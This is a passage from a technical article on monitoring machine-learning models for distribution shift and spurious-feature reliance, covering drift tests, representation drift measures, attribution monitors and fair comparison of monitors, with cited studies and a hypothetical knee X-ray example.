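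A shift that a drift detector finds may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues divided photographs of rotating objects by viewing angle, and their tests correctly detected the difference between the two halves, but the classifier was just as accurate on both. The tests even detected a harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes in one set lean slightly more to the right.

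One proposed way to judge whether a change is harmful is to label the new images that look least like the old ones and check the classifier's accuracy on those. This still requires some labels, but far fewer than checking every image.

### Detecting a shift is not detecting reliance

A drift detector tests whether something has changed, but measuring reliance requires knowing what would happen if one feature changed. Model A diagnoses arthritis from the gap between the bones and model B from the hospital tag, but they share every layer except the last. A drift test on the shared layers therefore gives the same result for both models on the same data. The table assumes a test of this kind that examines the activations jointly.

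| Change at the hospital | Shared layers drift? | Model A's predictions drift? | Model B's predictions drift? | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians stop using tags | Yes | No | Yes | 90% | 50% |
| Technicians tag at random | Yes | No | No | 90% | 50% |
| Share of patients with arthritis rises from 50% to 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% | 90% |

The test on the shared layers raises an alarm for both models in every row, so it can't be used to tell which one relies on the tag. Drift in the predictions is a little more informative. When technicians stop using tags and nothing else changes, only model B's predictions shift. The missing tags amount to an accidental edit of the input, so an engineer who knew that only the tags had changed could conclude that model B relies on them.

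But she rarely knows that. When more patients have arthritis, both models' predictions shift, although both work as well as before. When tagging becomes random, model B fails but still predicts arthritis as often as before. A drift alarm is a good reason to collect labels or edit some films, but it can't replace testing the models with them.

### When the model changes instead of the data

An engineer may also want to know whether an update has changed a model. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) measures this change by giving the same inputs to the old and new versions. For each version, the method computes the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs at a chosen layer, then ranks those distances. It defines drift as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the rank correlation between the two lists.

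Suppose three films have pairwise distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in the old version and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 in the new one. The ranks change from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 3, 2, which gives a correlation of 0.5 and a drift of 0.5. If every distance had doubled, the ranks would be the same and the drift would be zero.

Raju compared 23 language models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The average drift was 25.1%, compared with 12.9% on CKA, a standard measure of similarity between representations. Raju describes this as greater sensitivity, but the two measures use different scales, so a larger number doesn't by itself mean better detection.

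Tests with a known outcome are more informative. Raju added increasing amounts of noise to 26 models that represent sentences and measured how much accuracy they lost on a sentiment task. Raju's drift measure tracked this loss about as well as CKA and Procrustes distance did, with rank correlations of 0.927, 0.937 and 0.935 respectively. It reached the alarm threshold of 5% drift before CKA in 19 models and at the same time in the other seven. The lead was small, with average noise levels at the alarm of 0.123 for Raju's measure and 0.136 for CKA.

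Measures of drift in a model's earlier layers can miss changes in its reliance on spurious features. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced this reliance by retraining only the last layer, which left the earlier layers unchanged, so any measure of drift in those layers would have been zero.

### Monitoring feature attributions

A monitor could instead track how much each feature contributes to the predictions. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, note that Amazon's and Google's machine-learning platforms already offer this. It is appealing for detecting reliance because if the tag's contribution suddenly changed, the engineer would learn that the model had been using it.

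Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, developed a monitor of this kind for tabular data. It uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. To find a feature's share, one adds the features in every possible order and averages how much the prediction changes when that feature comes in. For a linear model with independent features, the share of feature *j* is

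$$S_j = a_j(x_j - \mu_j)$$

where *a_j* is its weight and *μ_j* its average value. The monitor computes these shares for reference data and for new data, then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier's AUROC is about 0.5, the model is using its features in the same way as before. If it is higher, the classifier's own weights show which features' contributions have changed.

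Mougan and colleagues built three artificial cases in which this does better than simpler monitors.

In one case, a feature that the model didn't use shifted by one standard deviation. An input monitor raised an alarm, but the attribution monitor correctly did not, because the feature's share of the attribution was zero before and after the shift. Similarly, in the knee example, if the data had a column for the tag and technicians stopped using tags, the attribution monitor would raise an alarm for model B but not for model A.

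In another case, changes in two features cancelled out. The model added *x*₁, which ranged from 0 to 1, and *x*₂, which ranged from 1 to 2. The new data swapped the two ranges. The predictions kept the same distribution, so a prediction monitor missed the change. But the range of *x*₁'s share rose from [−0.5, 0.5] to [0.5, 1.5], and the range of *x*₂'s share fell by the same amount.

The remaining case changed only the correlation between two features, from 0 to 0.2. A monitor that checked one feature at a time did not detect the shift, but the attributions clearly changed. The model had learned to predict the product *x*₁*x*₂. Since both features had a mean of zero, each one's attribution was about *x*₁*x*₂/2, and its average rose from 0 to 0.1. The predictions also changed, and a joint test on the inputs detected the shift too, so the advantage of attributions here is limited.

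It also depends on the model combining its features. Model B uses only the tag, so its attribution for the tag depends on nothing else. When tagging becomes random, half the films still have a tag, so the distribution of this attribution stays the same. The monitor would not detect the change, even though the model's accuracy would fall to 50%.

Some versions of Shapley values account for correlations between features, and these would respond to random tagging. But they would also attribute part of model A's predictions to the tag, because the tag usually agrees with the gap. The engineer could no longer tell from the attributions which model uses the tag.

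Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect concept drift or predict a loss of accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) shows that attributions can reveal concept drift if new labels are available. An engineer trains a second model on the newly labelled data and compares its attributions with the old model's.

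#### Stable attributions during a failure

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that attributions can look stable while a model's performance drops. They trained tree-based classifiers, added noise to the inputs, and checked whether the features with the largest average Shapley values stayed the same. On one artificial dataset, a classifier's AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.846, but its five most important features and their order did not change.

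Their most worrying example used records from COMPAS, a system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. When the researchers added strong noise to age and race, the false positive rate rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the privileged group. Age was not among the five most important features before or after, so a monitor that tracked only the top five would not have flagged age.

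This doesn't directly contradict Mougan and colleagues, who compare the full distribution of attributions rather than a short list of averages, which can hide large changes for individual people. Decker and colleagues raise the more general concern that attribution methods can themselves become unreliable on shifted data. They also say it remains unclear when a change in attributions reliably signals a loss of performance.

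Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitors and raising an alarm if any of them reacts. Their combined monitor raised an alarm in all 22 combinations of dataset, noise and model they report. But every combination included some drift, and in several the classifier performed almost exactly as well as before. A monitor that always raised an alarm would have had the same record, so the experiment can't show how often theirs would raise false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to test for this.

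### Comparing monitors fairly

Comparing monitors requires negative cases like those found in use. Gavin_Lee also tested whether internal monitors could detect clips manipulated to fool the speech detectors. The easy test used untouched studio recordings as negative cases. A harder test used 13,685 clips with harmless changes, mostly added noise but also MP3 compression and resampling. The table shows one monitor for each model.

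| Result | AASIST monitor | SSL-AASIST monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC against untouched clips | 0.987 | 0.823 |
| AUROC against harmlessly changed clips | 0.851 | 0.920 |
| Harmlessly changed clips flagged, with the threshold set on untouched clips | 73% | 2.5% |

The monitor that does better on the easy test is the worse choice for a company whose recordings are compressed or noisy. Even the harder test is probably too easy, because it contains no phone calls, echoes or background noise.

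The figure of 73% also makes the AASIST monitor look worse than it is, because it reflects a threshold chosen for different recordings. Comparing monitors fairly requires setting each one's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on realistic data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the AASIST monitor caught 61% of manipulated clips when the harmless clips were MP3 files and 55% when they contained noise.

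Raju's results show how much the threshold can matter. In cases where a model had lost less than 1% of its accuracy, Procrustes distance raised false alarms 44% of the time, compared with 7.3% for Raju's measure. The two measures were much closer in a test with subtler changes, where both had a false-alarm rate of 5%. Procrustes distance detected 85.4% of the harmful changes in that test, and Raju's measure detected 90.2%.

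Detection rates can also understate the value of a monitor that is hard to evade while still fooling the speech detector. When clips were also manipulated to evade the AASIST monitor, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.088, but the share of manipulated clips that fooled the speech detector fell from 92.2% to 13.0%.

When errors fall mostly in one class, as they did for genuine speech in the new collection, a monitor needs to be evaluated within each class. Otherwise, it may score well just by telling the classes apart. For the knee model, the engineer should check separately how well a monitor finds errors among arthritic patients and among healthy ones.

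A test of reliance detection must include negative cases from models that receive the same shifted data but don't rely on the feature. Suppose an auditor uses readings from model B after tagging becomes random as positive cases, and readings from model A before the change as negative cases. A joint drift test on the shared layers could reach an AUROC close to 1, even though it gives the same reading for both models on the same films. If the readings from model A are also taken after the change, the drift test's AUROC is 0.5.
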